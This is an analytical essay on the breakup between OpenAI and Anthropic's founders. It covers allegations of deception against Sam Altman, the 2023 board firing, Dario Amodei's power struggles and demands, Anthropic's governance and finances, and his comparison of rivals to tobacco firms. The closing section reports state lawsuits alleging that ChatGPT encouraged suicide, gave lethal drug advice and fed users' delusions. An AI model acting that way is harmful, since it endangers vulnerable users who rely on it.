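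Sutskever had assembled about 70 pages of Slack messages and other material to show the other directors why Altman and Brockman should not run the company. Thezvi reports that Sutskever was so afraid of Altman that he sent the material as disappearing messages. The alleged deceptions include offering the same job to two people, giving contradictory stories about who should appear on a live stream, and misleading people about safety requirements. The alleged job offers resemble the promises of 2018, when Altman also told different colleagues what each wanted to hear.

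Sutskever is a valuable witness because he had no obvious reason to side with Amodei. The two were never close friends, Amodei had not wanted him in charge in 2018, and Sutskever had supported the Countries Plan, which Amodei hated. Yet Sutskever concluded that Altman's behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI".

In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit in October 2025, Sutskever confirmed under oath that he had written that Altman showed a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He also testified that most of his material had come from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and that he had not checked all of it with the people involved. The jury found against Musk only because he had sued too late, so it did not rule on any of these claims.

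Farrow and Marantz write that neither Sutskever's memos nor Amodei's notes contain a single piece of conclusive evidence. Many of the incidents might seem minor individually, and the case against Altman depends on how many there are. Judging someone's reliability by the number of incidents is reasonable if the incidents are separate and most were not reported secondhand.

In one of the better-supported incidents, Microsoft released an early version of the technology behind ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, learned of it when an employee stopped her on her way out of a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it, which made it hard for them to supervise safety. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the New Yorker that the matter had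 been "completely ignored".

On a tense call after the firing, the board pressed Altman to admit to a pattern of deception. People on the call told the New Yorker that he replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman doesn't recall saying this.

Some of the directors had ties to Amodei's circle. Helen Toner, who voted to dismiss Altman, had worked at Karnofsky's philanthropy. But nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Their shares would have lost much of their value without him, so they had a reason to sign whether or not they thought he was honest. Still, the letter makes it hard to argue that everyone who had worked for Altman found him impossible to trust.

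A later complaint concerns OpenAI's public pledge in 2023 to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on the control of very advanced AI. Four people who worked on or with the team told Farrow and Marantz that it received between one and two per cent. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, complained to Murati, who told him that the pledge had never been realistic. Leike now works at Anthropic, but he was at OpenAI when he complained. Altman may have meant the pledge when OpenAI made it, which would make this a case of overpromising, but anyone who joined the team because of it would still have been let down.

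### The approach to Amodei and the outside review

The directors' talks with Amodei about leading a merged company may not have got far. In a deposition quoted by Daily Sabah, a former OpenAI executive said the directors considered the idea "extremely briefly" before moving on. Sutskever's testimony that Anthropic was excited at first suggests the idea was more than a passing remark, but both accounts could be true if the talks lasted a day or so.

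The approach shows that the directors thought Amodei could run OpenAI, but not that he was right about Altman. His critics can also point out that he might have gained control of the company whose chief executive he had spent years criticising. Many OpenAI employees were furious when they heard about the proposal, and Daily Sabah reports that they were still angry after Altman returned.

OpenAI then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. According to the company's announcement in March 2024, the firm found that the directors had fired Altman because their relationship with him had broken down and they no longer trusted him. It found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. The firm also found that the board had the right to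 fire Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

This finding is narrower than the acquittal some people take it for. "Did not mandate removal" means that the board could have kept him, and a board can keep a chief executive who has misled it. The announcement attributed the firing to a loss of trust but did not address whether the directors were right to lose it, which is what matters for Amodei's charge.

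OpenAI never released a written report, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers reached their findings. Thezvi thinks the investigation was "mostly fake", arguing that it looked mainly for crimes and ignored the wider pattern the old board had complained about. Thezvi is a harsh critic of Altman, but believes Altman's account of the falling-out with Musk over Musk's own. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings, but a person with direct knowledge told the New Yorker that this was "an absolute, outright lie".

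### What Amodei and Altman said in 2026

In a June 2026 Bloomberg interview with Emily Chang, Amodei explained his departure from OpenAI mainly by distrust. He saw no point in arguing with people if "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them". His earlier public explanation had been about the trust within the group that left, but this time he added that he didn't trust the people they were leaving. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he left OpenAI* quotes the interview at length.

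Amodei said he was "completely at peace" with each company going its own way, and that the market and public opinion would decide who won. When Chang asked about cooperation on safety, he said some people in AI do trust each other. He gave the example of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whom he had known for 15 years. Anthropic buys computing power from Google and exchanges safety ideas with it.

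Amodei plans to deal with companies he doesn't trust by first getting the trustworthy ones to agree on standards. He argued that if most of the industry does the right thing, the others will come under pressure to do the same. This would avoid relying on Altman's word, but somebody would still have to check that every company, including Anthropic and its allies, was following the standards.

In April, two months before the interview, Altman criticised how Anthropic talks about OpenAI, complaining on the "Core Memory" podcast that "the way certain other labs talk about us hasn't helped". Somebody attacked his home that month, days after the New Yorker published its investigation, and he partly blamed the article. He has said little about whether he broke his promises to Amodei beyond what he told Farrow and Marantz.

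## Power and credit inside OpenAI

Some of Amodei's former colleagues believe he wanted more authority and recognition than OpenAI gave him, and that he talked about safety so much because it won arguments. A profile of Amodei in the newsletter Big Technology (2025), based on more than two dozen interviews, reported that some people at OpenAI saw his concern with safety as a way to take control of the company. According to 量子位, OpenAI's managers came to suspect the same, while Amodei suspected that they would drop any safety measure that got in the way of business.

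If these colleagues are right, the split was fairly ordinary. Amodei had already been through something similar at Baidu, the Chinese search company where he worked before Google. Big Technology reports that people there fought over control of AI technology as it became more valuable, and that the lab eventually fell apart.

### The dismissals of 2017

Amodei and Brockman got on well at first. Hagey writes in To Vima that after Amodei joined in 2016, the two stayed up late training AI agents to beat video games. By 2017, Universe, an early OpenAI project to train agents to play games and use computers as people do, was in trouble. Musk, still the main funder, asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet listing every employee and the important contribution each had made.

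OpenAI then dismissed between 10 and 20 per cent of its 60 employees, or six to twelve people. One of those dismissed later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei watched his colleagues go one by one and was horrified by what he considered needless cruelty.

The episode damaged Amodei's opinion of Brockman and Sutskever, and it was the reason he wanted neither of them in charge when Altman made his conflicting promises in 2018. It had nothing to do with dangerous AI, and it doesn't fit the story about ambition very well either, because Amodei kept his own job and was upset about how OpenAI treated other people. Hagey doesn't say who chose the people to dismiss. Once Musk, who was paying the bills, had asked for a list, Brockman and Sutskever may not have had much choice, and Amodei may have blamed them for a decision that was mostly Musk's.

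The spreadsheet probably also made people at OpenAI more sensitive about credit, because they had just seen that a colleague whose contribution looked small on paper could lose their job.

### Who could work on the language models

The worst fight over a project was about the language models. Alec Radford had laid the groundwork, and the first GPT came out in 2018. It often produced broken text, but it was clearly better than earlier programs. Amodei had a particular reason to care about the project, because in 2017 he had written a 26-page internal essay called "Big Blob of Compute". As 龙 summarises it, the essay argued that machine intelligence is essentially a matter of scale and that larger models are smarter. If so, Radford's models could become very capable mainly by getting bigger, and whoever ran the project would run OpenAI's most important work.

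Brockman wanted to join the project, which Daniela Amodei led with Radford. According to Hagey in To Vima, Dario Amodei, who was research director, didn't want him involved at all. Brockman appealed to Altman, who lobbied Dario to let him in. Daniela told Brockman that he couldn't work on it. When Altman asked her whether she could see any way to include him, she replied that she would rather step down as the project's leader. Altman asked her to stay in the role and said he would look for another solution.

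At a staff meeting afterwards, Dario listed many reasons for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford didn't want to work with him. Radford was mortified because he felt senior executives were using his preferences in a proxy war. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave in. Hagey doesn't date any of this, but Altman was already in charge and Amodei was not yet a vice president, so it must have happened in 2018 or 2019.

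In making the offer, Daniela was prepared to lose her own position, which is unusual for someone grabbing power. But the offer also put pressure on Altman, who would have had to replace a project leader to please Brockman, and her brother would still have been research director.

Dario Amodei's conduct at the meeting is harder to defend. If Radford didn't want to work with Brockman, that was a good reason to keep them apart, since the project depended heavily on Radford. Amodei could have told Altman this in private. Instead he told the whole staff what a researcher thought of a senior executive, apparently without the researcher's consent.

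Radford's reluctance is also the only reason on Amodei's list that Hagey reports, and it has nothing obvious to do with safety. But Amodei considered Brockman power-hungry and reckless, according to 龙. He wrote in his private notes that he had once pressed Brockman about his priorities and Brockman had answered "money and power". Brockman disputes this. If Amodei believed this about Brockman, he could have seen keeping him away from the most powerful models as a precaution, though rivals in any company say similar things about each other.

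Sutskever had worked on the same spreadsheet as Brockman and, in Roose's account, backed the same Countries Plan. Yet nobody reports that Amodei tried to keep Sutskever off the language project, and Hagey describes no quarrel between Amodei and Sutskever over credit. Sutskever may simply not have asked to join, but the difference suggests that Amodei's objection to Brockman was partly personal. Amodei still refused to work with Brockman in late 2020.

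### Speaking for OpenAI

Amodei's standing rose as his team launched GPT-2 and GPT-3, but he sometimes felt he didn't get the recognition he deserved. According to The Decoder's reading of the March report, he constantly felt overlooked, above all in his relationship with Brockman. Amodei told people that Altman underplayed his role. He was annoyed that Brockman went on a podcast to discuss subjects such as OpenAI's charter, to which Brockman had contributed less than he had. By his own account, Amodei had started drafting the charter himself in early 2018.

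That same year, Hagey writes in To Vima, Brockman asked Amodei to check a fact on a slide for an important meeting. Amodei asked who the slides were for. Brockman said that he and Altman were going to see Barack Obama, and Amodei was angry that they had not told him about the meeting.

In 2019 Amodei asked for a promotion to vice president of research, and Altman agreed. In an email to the board that November, Altman wrote that Amodei would report directly to him and would get the same PR treatment as the co-founders Brockman and Sutskever. The email also recorded Amodei's promise not to denigrate other people's projects. It reads like a bargain in which Amodei got publicity and status in return for better manners, though Hagey doesn't say that either was a condition of the other. A chief executive doesn't normally write to his directors about how much press an employee will get, so the subject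 must have been causing real trouble.

Altman had some reason to ask for the promise. Big Technology had already reported in 2025 that Amodei could be abrasive and sometimes disparaged projects he didn't believe in. In the same profile, Michael Berry, who supervised Amodei's doctorate at Princeton, calls him the most talented graduate student he ever had. Berry remembers him as "kind of a proud person" who was used to applause and got little of it there. But Berry also thought that Amodei cared about teamwork and technical progress, which served him badly in a system built to reward individual achievement.

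Amodei might have had better reasons than vanity for wanting to appear in public. The person who explains a charter on a podcast influences how people understand its promises, and Amodei thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take those promises seriously enough. This defence is weaker for the Obama meeting, unless he expected Altman and Brockman to tell a former president something false or foolish, and there is no sign that he did. Of the grievances in Hagey's account, those about credit have the least to do with safety.

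### The peer reviews of March 2020

The truce lasted only a few months. By March 2020 relations among the executives were so tense that Altman asked them to write reviews of one another. Brockman wrote a long one about Daniela, accusing her of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. He showed it to Altman first, and Altman called it "tough but fair". Daniela rebutted it point by point. The argument got so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw his review from her file.

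Altman had presumably hoped to ease tensions, but he took Brockman's side by approving Brockman's review in advance. Not long before, Altman had accused Daniela and her brother of plotting against him.

Hagey doesn't say which processes Brockman meant. His complaint could have been about office politics, if Daniela had made people fill in forms before hiring somebody, or about a safeguard, if she had made them get approval before giving outsiders access to a model. The two Chinese summaries of Roose's article describe her conflicts differently. 龙 links her growing conflicts with management to her taking over more technical teams, which sounds like a struggle over territory. 量子位 reports that she clashed repeatedly with Brockman and Murati over safety.

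### Complaints about "the pandas"

Colleagues called the group around Amodei "the pandas". He liked pandas and had worn a panda outfit to his sister's costume-themed wedding. Many people outside the group resented that its members met privately, talked in their own Slack channels and used safety jargon that non-technical staff couldn't follow. 量子位's sources outside the group increasingly saw it as a separate faction inside OpenAI.

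The most damaging complaint is about how Amodei argued. A former colleague told Roose, in 龙's summary, that Amodei often announced that OpenAI must do something because it was morally right. Saying "because of safety" became a way to win any argument, since anyone who opposed him sounded as if they didn't care whether AI was safe. This infuriated the teams that didn't work on safety. Some colleagues found his long memos on technology and values inspiring, while others thought he wrote them so that everyone would know the ideas were his.

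OpenAI's charter put safety at the centre of its mission, so it was legitimate to appeal to safety in an argument. But nobody could test most of the claims. In 2019, a colleague who thought a particular precaution against AGI was pointless couldn't prove it, because AGI didn't exist. So people who shared Amodei's aim but doubted his methods could easily lose the argument without being persuaded.

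Clark told Big Technology that the group spent half its time trying to convince others of its views and the other half working. This suggests that mentioning safety ended discussions less often than the former colleague remembers. Some of the people who now complain about Amodei work for his main competitor or own shares in it, just as Clark has a stake in Anthropic.

### Whether anyone can separate control from safety

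By 2020 Amodei had won most of these contests. Brockman was off the language project, and Amodei had the title he wanted, a direct line to Altman and a written assurance of equal publicity. OpenAI had also put him in charge of GPT-3, which was about 100 times the size of its predecessor and cost tens of millions of dollars to build. Big Technology reports that he had 50 to 60 per cent of the company's computing power for it.

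But Amodei didn't decide when OpenAI released a model, how it used the technology, whom it hired and fired, or how it presented itself to the world. "Many of those things," he told Big Technology, "are not things that you control just by training the models." Someone worried about the misuse of GPT-3 would have wanted those powers, which are more or less the powers of a chief executive.

We can infer very little about whether Amodei was motivated by safety or ambition from the fact that he wanted control of the company's most capable system. Safety policy for such a system consists largely of decisions about how big to make it, what tests to run and who may use it. Someone who cares about those decisions will try to control the project or keep a reckless colleague out of it, and so will someone ambitious. A fight over Universe would have looked more clearly like a fight over territory, because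 nobody expected a struggling game-playing project to endanger the public.

Amodei's view of safety made the problem worse. *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI*, describes him as wanting to speed up the development of AI while holding back its adoption. To do that, he had to build powerful models and then have a say over what happened to them. The chapter also points out that several of OpenAI's commercial successes began as safety projects, including the research on how models improve with scale and the use of human feedback to train them. The people doing that work therefore had both safety and commercial reasons to guard it.

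Hao argues that the underlying disagreement was real. Anthropic's founders took the possibility of AI devastating civilisation much more seriously than Altman did, so conduct that others might have seen as normal executive manoeuvring looked to Amodei like a threat to humanity. This explains how he could be sincere about safety and still fight over podcasts and slides. Thinking about colleagues this way is also risky, because almost any slight can count as evidence that they are dangerous. Hao criticises both camps, writing that each claimed the moral authority to keep AI development under its own adherents' control.

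OpenAI made a similar charge in 2025, when a spokesperson told Big Technology that AI should not be only for those who call it "too risky for anyone but themselves to develop safely". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said much the same about Amodei after the two disagreed over chip exports. Amodei called Huang's claim "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" and said he wanted other companies to copy Anthropic's safety practices.

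Cases in which safety conflicted with Amodei's own authority would be better evidence of his motives. Ambition would be a poor explanation if he had ever proposed that someone outside his circle approve releases, including those of his own team's models, and his critics would have a strong case if he had resisted such a check on GPT-3. No published account describes him doing either. The closest case is his decision to go ahead with GPT-3 even though his own safety team had worried that it might be AGI, and his critics could fairly ask whether he would have trusted Brockman to take the same risk.

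Some of the missing evidence probably still exists. Brockman's review and Daniela's rebuttal would show whether the processes they fought over related to releasing models. Notes from the staff meeting would show Amodei's other objections to Brockman, and whether any concerned how Brockman would have tested or released a language model. Radford could say whether he really objected to working with Brockman, and whether Amodei asked before telling everyone.

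## Safety as the reason for leaving, and the terms of the exit

Amodei's public explanation for leaving OpenAI is that its leaders weren't careful enough with a technology they all expected to be powerful. He gave it in most detail early in 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. The president of the council, an American foreign-policy institute, asked him why he had left and warned him that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission marketing. Amodei said that he and his future co-founders had been among the first to see, in 2019 and 2020, that AI models kept improving with more data and computing power. He thought OpenAI's leaders mostly agreed. But he also thought that the makers of such important models had to get them right, because the models were hard to control and people and governments could misuse them. "We didn't feel that the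 leadership there was taking these things seriously," he said, and declined to go into the reasons.

By this account, the two sides agreed on building ever larger models but disagreed about how carefully to do it. Safety is therefore hard to separate from distrust, because judging how careful someone will be partly means judging that person. Amodei stressed the distrust when he spoke to Bloomberg in June 2026, although Business Today (2026) summarised his reasons as concerns about safety and governance.

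Amodei made both statements years after he left, when he was competing with OpenAI. An email from 2019 is better evidence, because he had no company of his own to promote then. According to 量子位, he wrote to colleagues that OpenAI's progress on safety might not last and that commercial pressure would probably override it. 龙 reports that he disliked the decision to commercialise OpenAI at all, because its founders had promised research free of any need to make money.

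Amodei considered going to Google's DeepMind, most likely because he trusted Hassabis. Ambition doesn't explain the idea very well, because he would have worked under Hassabis there. Neither does a wish to escape commercial pressure, because DeepMind belonged to one of the richest companies in the world.

### The conditions for staying

In late 2020, Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. According to Hagey in To Vima, Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman. Both Chinese summaries of Roose's account report a different demand, that the safety team be able to veto new product releases.

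Hagey doesn't mention the veto, and neither summary mentions the board or Brockman. Readers of Hagey alone would think Amodei left over rank and a personal quarrel, while readers of the summaries alone would think he left over safety. He probably made all three demands, perhaps in different conversations.

The veto is the best evidence for the official explanation. OpenAI was just starting to sell access to GPT-3, so the power to stop releases would have cost it money, and Amodei had already argued with Altman about which customers were getting access. But 量子位 adds that Amodei was to lead the safety team himself, so he would have personally held a veto over models that his own researchers had built. Giving the veto to an outside reviewer might have protected the public just as well, and his critics would have found it much harder to call that a grab for power.

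Reporting to the board fits the distrust of Altman, since Amodei had good reason to want to brief the directors himself if he believed that Altman misled them. The change would also have made Amodei roughly Altman's equal, because a chief executive has little authority over someone who reports to the board. Karnofsky, Amodei's brother-in-law, was one of the directors. This condition therefore supports ambition as an explanation about as well as it supports distrust.

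The refusal to work with Brockman has the least to do with safety. Amodei considered Brockman reckless, but a veto would have let him block anything dangerous that Brockman wanted to release. He asked for Brockman's exclusion as well, which suggests that he still resented the 2017 layoffs and the fight over the language models.

Altman could hardly have agreed to everything. He would have kept the title of chief executive while a deputy decided what the company could sell, reported to someone other than him and refused to deal with the company's president. OpenAI rejected the veto, and the talks about staying broke down.

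龙 reports that Amodei knew Altman would probably refuse the veto and hoped the demand would push Altman into a compromise. Negotiators often ask for more than they expect to get, so this doesn't make the demand insincere. But it does make the demand weaker evidence that Amodei left over safety, because it shows his opening position and not what he would have settled for. If Altman had offered an independent safety review of every release and Amodei had still left, the official explanation would be much less convincing. None of the accounts describes a counter-offer.

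### Market companies and public-good companies

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into two types. A market company, such as OpenAI, expects to make the world better by building and selling products that benefit people, eventually including AGI. A public-good company does safety research and works directly on the dangers and opportunities of AGI. Hagey reports that Amodei thought the ideal mix was 75 per cent public good and 25 per cent market.

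At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei gave interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models and why they behave as they do, as an example of a public good. Economists use that term for something people can benefit from without paying, which gives businesses little reason to produce it. Amodei said Anthropic had kept a team on interpretability from the start and published all of the team's work, although the research had no commercial value for about four years.

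The memo supports the safety explanation in a way that the conditions for staying do not. It is an argument about what an AI company is for, and as Hagey describes it, it would still make sense if Altman and Brockman had been model colleagues. But Amodei wrote it when he was already leaving and needed to justify a new company. He also conceded a good deal in it, since he had no objection to selling AI as long as that wasn't the main thing the company did.

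Hagey doesn't say what the percentages measure. They could refer to staff, spending, or which aim should take priority when the two conflict. The answer matters for judging whether Anthropic has lived up to them.

### How the group left

By then, the idea of a new company was at least a year old. When Amodei was considering a move to DeepMind in 2019, Jared Kaplan, a physics professor who worked on OpenAI's scaling research, asked why he didn't take everyone who cared about safety and start a company instead. This was before Altman accused the Amodeis, in early 2020, of plotting, but there is no account of them acting on the idea that early.

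During 2020 Amodei assembled a group of seven co-founders, including himself. They set up a secret Slack channel called "BATNA", short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", which is what a negotiator will do if talks fail. Their alternative was to leave together, and they used the channel to discuss which researchers to take, where to find money, how many GPUs (the chips that train AI models) they would need, and what to call the company. A good alternative makes it easier to hold out for difficult terms, so the channel probably made Amodei less willing to compromise with Altman.

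Once it was clear that Altman wouldn't meet the demands, the group hired lawyers, and Daniela Amodei led the negotiations over leaving. The group called these talks "the divorce", a name that Karen Hao also uses for the split in *Gods and Demons*. According to 龙, the two sides agreed on these terms:

- For a few weeks the group could recruit the OpenAI employees it wanted. After that, it would not poach any for a year.
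- The group could take some internal research documents with it.
- Neither side would disparage the other in public.

These were fairly generous terms for people leaving to start a competitor. OpenAI may have wanted them to leave quietly, or may not have expected a small safety laboratory to become much of a threat.

The non-disparagement promise also affects how much weight to give the founders' early statements. Amodei's remark that the people who left "really trusted each other" praises his own group without mentioning Altman, as someone bound by such a promise would. The polite official story is therefore poor evidence that the split was friendly. The promise covered only public statements, so calling OpenAI "evil" on Anthropic's Slack would not have broken it. Neither summary gives an end date. By early 2025 Amodei was telling an audience that OpenAI's leaders hadn't taken safety seriously,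 so either the promise had lapsed by then or he read it narrowly.

At a video meeting of OpenAI's whole staff in December 2020, Altman opened as usual with research news and then handed over to Amodei, who calmly said that he and six other leaders were resigning to start an AI organisation focused on safety. Shocked emojis filled the chat, and people wondered who would train GPT-4 and who their new manager would be. Clark typed "I love you all." Then all seven screens went black because OpenAI had removed them from the meeting, cut off their email and Slack accounts, and locked their laptops remotely.

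A few hours later the seven held their first meeting as a company. They had no computers, data or name, but they raised a toast, and 龙 writes that they laughed more than they had in months. They wanted to call the company Sparrow Systems, after a fable by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which sparrows look for an owl to help them without first working out how to control it. Somebody already owned the web address, so they settled on Anthropic.

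Anthropic's own filings also list seven co-founders, but Hagey writes that Dario, Daniela "and nearly a dozen other employees" left. The figures probably differ because seven people resigned at the meeting and the agreement then gave them a few weeks to recruit more. If "nearly a dozen" means ten or eleven, about 12 or 13 people left, five or six of them in the weeks after the meeting. The co-founder whom OpenAI had laid off in 2017 must have returned before leaving a second time.

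### From 50 people to a trillion-dollar company

Amodei's 2021 plan was for Anthropic to be a research laboratory of about 50 people, and he expected AGI to cost about $10 billion to build. By the summer of 2023, the company had around 160 employees, who ate together. Two years later it had thousands, in a guarded building where staff needed special permission to enter some floors.

Anthropic's finances grew faster than its staff. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's (2026) blog post on the company's share prospectus, puts revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, more than Anthropic had once expected AGI to cost. The company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in the same filing. Mowshowitz puts total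 computing commitments at about $800 billion, presumably because he includes other kinds of contract.

Anthropic raised another $81.3 billion when it listed in November, the largest share offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It sold the shares at $83, and their highest price that day valued the company at more than $2 trillion. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they closed at just over $97. CBS's figures would put Anthropic's value at the close at about $1.7 trillion, well above the $1.27 trillion that 钛媒体 gave. The two valuations probably differ because the sources counted shares differently, for example by including or excluding those that employees have yet to receive.

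The founding plan's forecast of size was badly wrong. The plan was also slightly odd from the start. If the founders meant to build AGI themselves, they were planning to spend $200 million per employee, and a laboratory could probably get that much only from investors or customers.

The 75/25 split is harder to judge because Anthropic hasn't published a breakdown of its staff or computing power. Its quarterly sales of $16.8 billion seem high for a company that devotes only a quarter of its effort to the market, though sales don't measure effort. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, which Anthropic tells investors it must do or lose to its rivals. He also thinks the company plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is written to sell shares, so it naturally emphasizes the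 business, but this one is still much closer to Amodei's description of a market company than to his alternative.

In Roose's account, one of Anthropic's founders describes the company's growth as a disaster brought on by success and fears that it might accidentally make things worse. 龙 attributes the remark to Daniela Amodei, while 量子位 attributes it to Clark.

Anthropic's defence is that safety research needs leading models, which take revenue to build. Some dangerous abilities appear only in the most capable systems, so researchers working with weaker ones may miss them or find them too late. Training a leading model costs billions of dollars, more than donors are likely to give year after year, but customers will pay for the results. On this view, most of Anthropic's spending on new models also counts towards the 75 per cent, because the same models earn money and give safety researchers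 something to study.

Amodei also argues that Anthropic can influence other AI companies. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that when Anthropic published rules tying its safeguards to the abilities of its models, other companies followed within months. Competitors have more reason to copy a company that is taking their customers than to copy a research institute that sells nothing.

I find the argument about research convincing only up to a point. Amodei's own group discovered how models improve with scale by studying models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and learned a lot from them about the expensive models to come. Some safety problems do need the latest systems, but that only justifies having access to one, not selling any particular number of products. The defence also has no natural stopping point, because every improvement at Anthropic gives OpenAI a reason to move faster,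 and then Anthropic needs a better model and more revenue to stay ahead.

OpenAI made much the same case for taking Microsoft's money in 2019. Amodei thought then that OpenAI would give in to commercial pressure. If he now believes that Anthropic can resist it, he needs to identify something Anthropic has that OpenAI lacked.

### What protects each company's mission

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty is weak on its own because the directors decide how to strike the balance, so who chooses the directors matters more.

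Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board and can remove the directors it has elected. The trustees have no financial interest in the company and are supposed to bring expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. According to Anthropic, one of them is Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and Bernanke's background somewhat supports that view.

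The founders are protected by a single special share, which gives a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The share carries no right to profits. Outside investors therefore can't outvote the founders on these matters, and Anthropic's large business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. This design may be a response to Microsoft obtaining a veto over OpenAI's mergers.

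Amodei now has more power than he asked for in 2020, though he shares it with six other people. The trust is the closest thing to an outside check that he is known to have accepted, which is evidence against the idea that he only wanted control. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them, and he expects the founders to run the company until enough of them leave. The trust is a weaker check on the founders than on shareholders who want Anthropic to make more money.

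OpenAI relies on its original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation too, and the foundation kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and dismiss the directors. PitchBook (2026), in a note for investors, considered Anthropic's arrangement simpler because it involves a single company. Amodei might have welcomed the foundation's safety committee in 2020, since it can halt the release of a model and its chairman is a professor who doesn't work for OpenAI. Anthropic's trust exercises its power by choosing directors and doesn't approve individual releases.

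Most of the OpenAI foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so they were largely supervising themselves. The staff revolt that brought Altman back in November 2023 showed that a board can have formal authority but little actual power. Anthropic's trustees could face a similar revolt if they replaced the directors who support Amodei. Anthropic's employees also have large financial stakes in the company and could support the founders by voting as well as by resigning.

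## The tobacco comparison and the "healthy alternative"

Anthropic now sells much the same product as OpenAI, on a similar scale and with shareholders to satisfy. This makes it awkward for Amodei to compare his rivals to tobacco companies, because the comparison also applies to Anthropic unless its product differs in some way that matters.

Hagey's report of the comparison is only a few words long. Combined with the phrase "healthy alternative", it amounts to an argument with four claims:

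1. AI does serious harm.
2. OpenAI and Anthropic's other rivals know this.
3. They sell it anyway, and hide or play down the harm.
4. Another company can sell a healthier version.

Hagey's paraphrase covers knowingly selling a harmful product but not concealing the harm. A fair comparison has to include the concealment, because many companies knowingly sell dangerous products, such as motorcycles and chainsaws, and aren't usually likened to Philip Morris.

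### Amodei's public version

Amodei made a similar comparison in public four months before Hagey's report, in a *60 Minutes* interview that CBS broadcast in November 2025. Explaining why Anthropic talks so much about what could go wrong, he said AI companies that kept quiet could end up like the cigarette or opioid companies, which knew about the dangers, didn't talk about them and certainly didn't prevent them.

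In public, Amodei was describing something that could happen to any AI company, including his own, while in private, according to Hagey, he was describing what his rivals already do. When the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected him and Altman to make decisions about AI, Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025), and called for more regulation.

A company can pass Amodei's public test by talking about the dangers and trying to prevent them. "Knowingly hawking a harmful product" is a much broader charge. It would fit even a company that warned its customers and kept selling, which arguably includes Anthropic. Amodei may have been blunter with his staff than on television, but the version he defended in public is easier to support.

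### What the cigarette makers did

By the end of 1953, researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer in studies of patients and had produced tumours in mice by painting cigarette tar on their skin. On 4 January 1954, most of the large American cigarette makers responded with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", said they believed their products were not injurious, and promised to pay for research. The industry set up a research body and used it for decades to argue that the science was unsettled.

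Some of the companies' staff knew that nicotine was addictive. In 1963 the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson, which had signed the Frank Statement, wrote in an internal memo that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

The US Justice Department sued the tobacco industry in 1999 under a law Congress wrote to fight organised crime. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against Philip Morris and several other companies in an opinion of more than 1,600 pages. She found that for about 50 years they had deceived the public about disease, addiction, second-hand smoke and their marketing to young people. She wrote that they had sold cigarettes "with zeal, with deception, with a single-minded focus on their financial success". An appeals court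 upheld most of her ruling in 2009.

Kessler held the tobacco companies liable for what they had told people about cigarettes, not for selling them, which was legal throughout. So whether the comparison fits OpenAI depends less on how dangerous AI is than on what OpenAI has said about the danger.

### The harm from chatbots

Smoking kills up to half of smokers who don't quit, and epidemiologists have measured the extra risk in studies of millions of people. Nobody has comparable figures for chatbots. The evidence that they cause harm consists mostly of individual cases, many of them in lawsuits.

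On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, analysed the complaints. The states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice, fed people's delusions, and weakened users' critical thinking.

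Some of the cases are about deaths. Iowa's petition cites parents who say ChatGPT encouraged their child to commit suicide, and others who say it told their teenage son he could safely take a combination of drugs that killed him (Opsahl, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, 2026). Idaho went much further and accused OpenAI of creating "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

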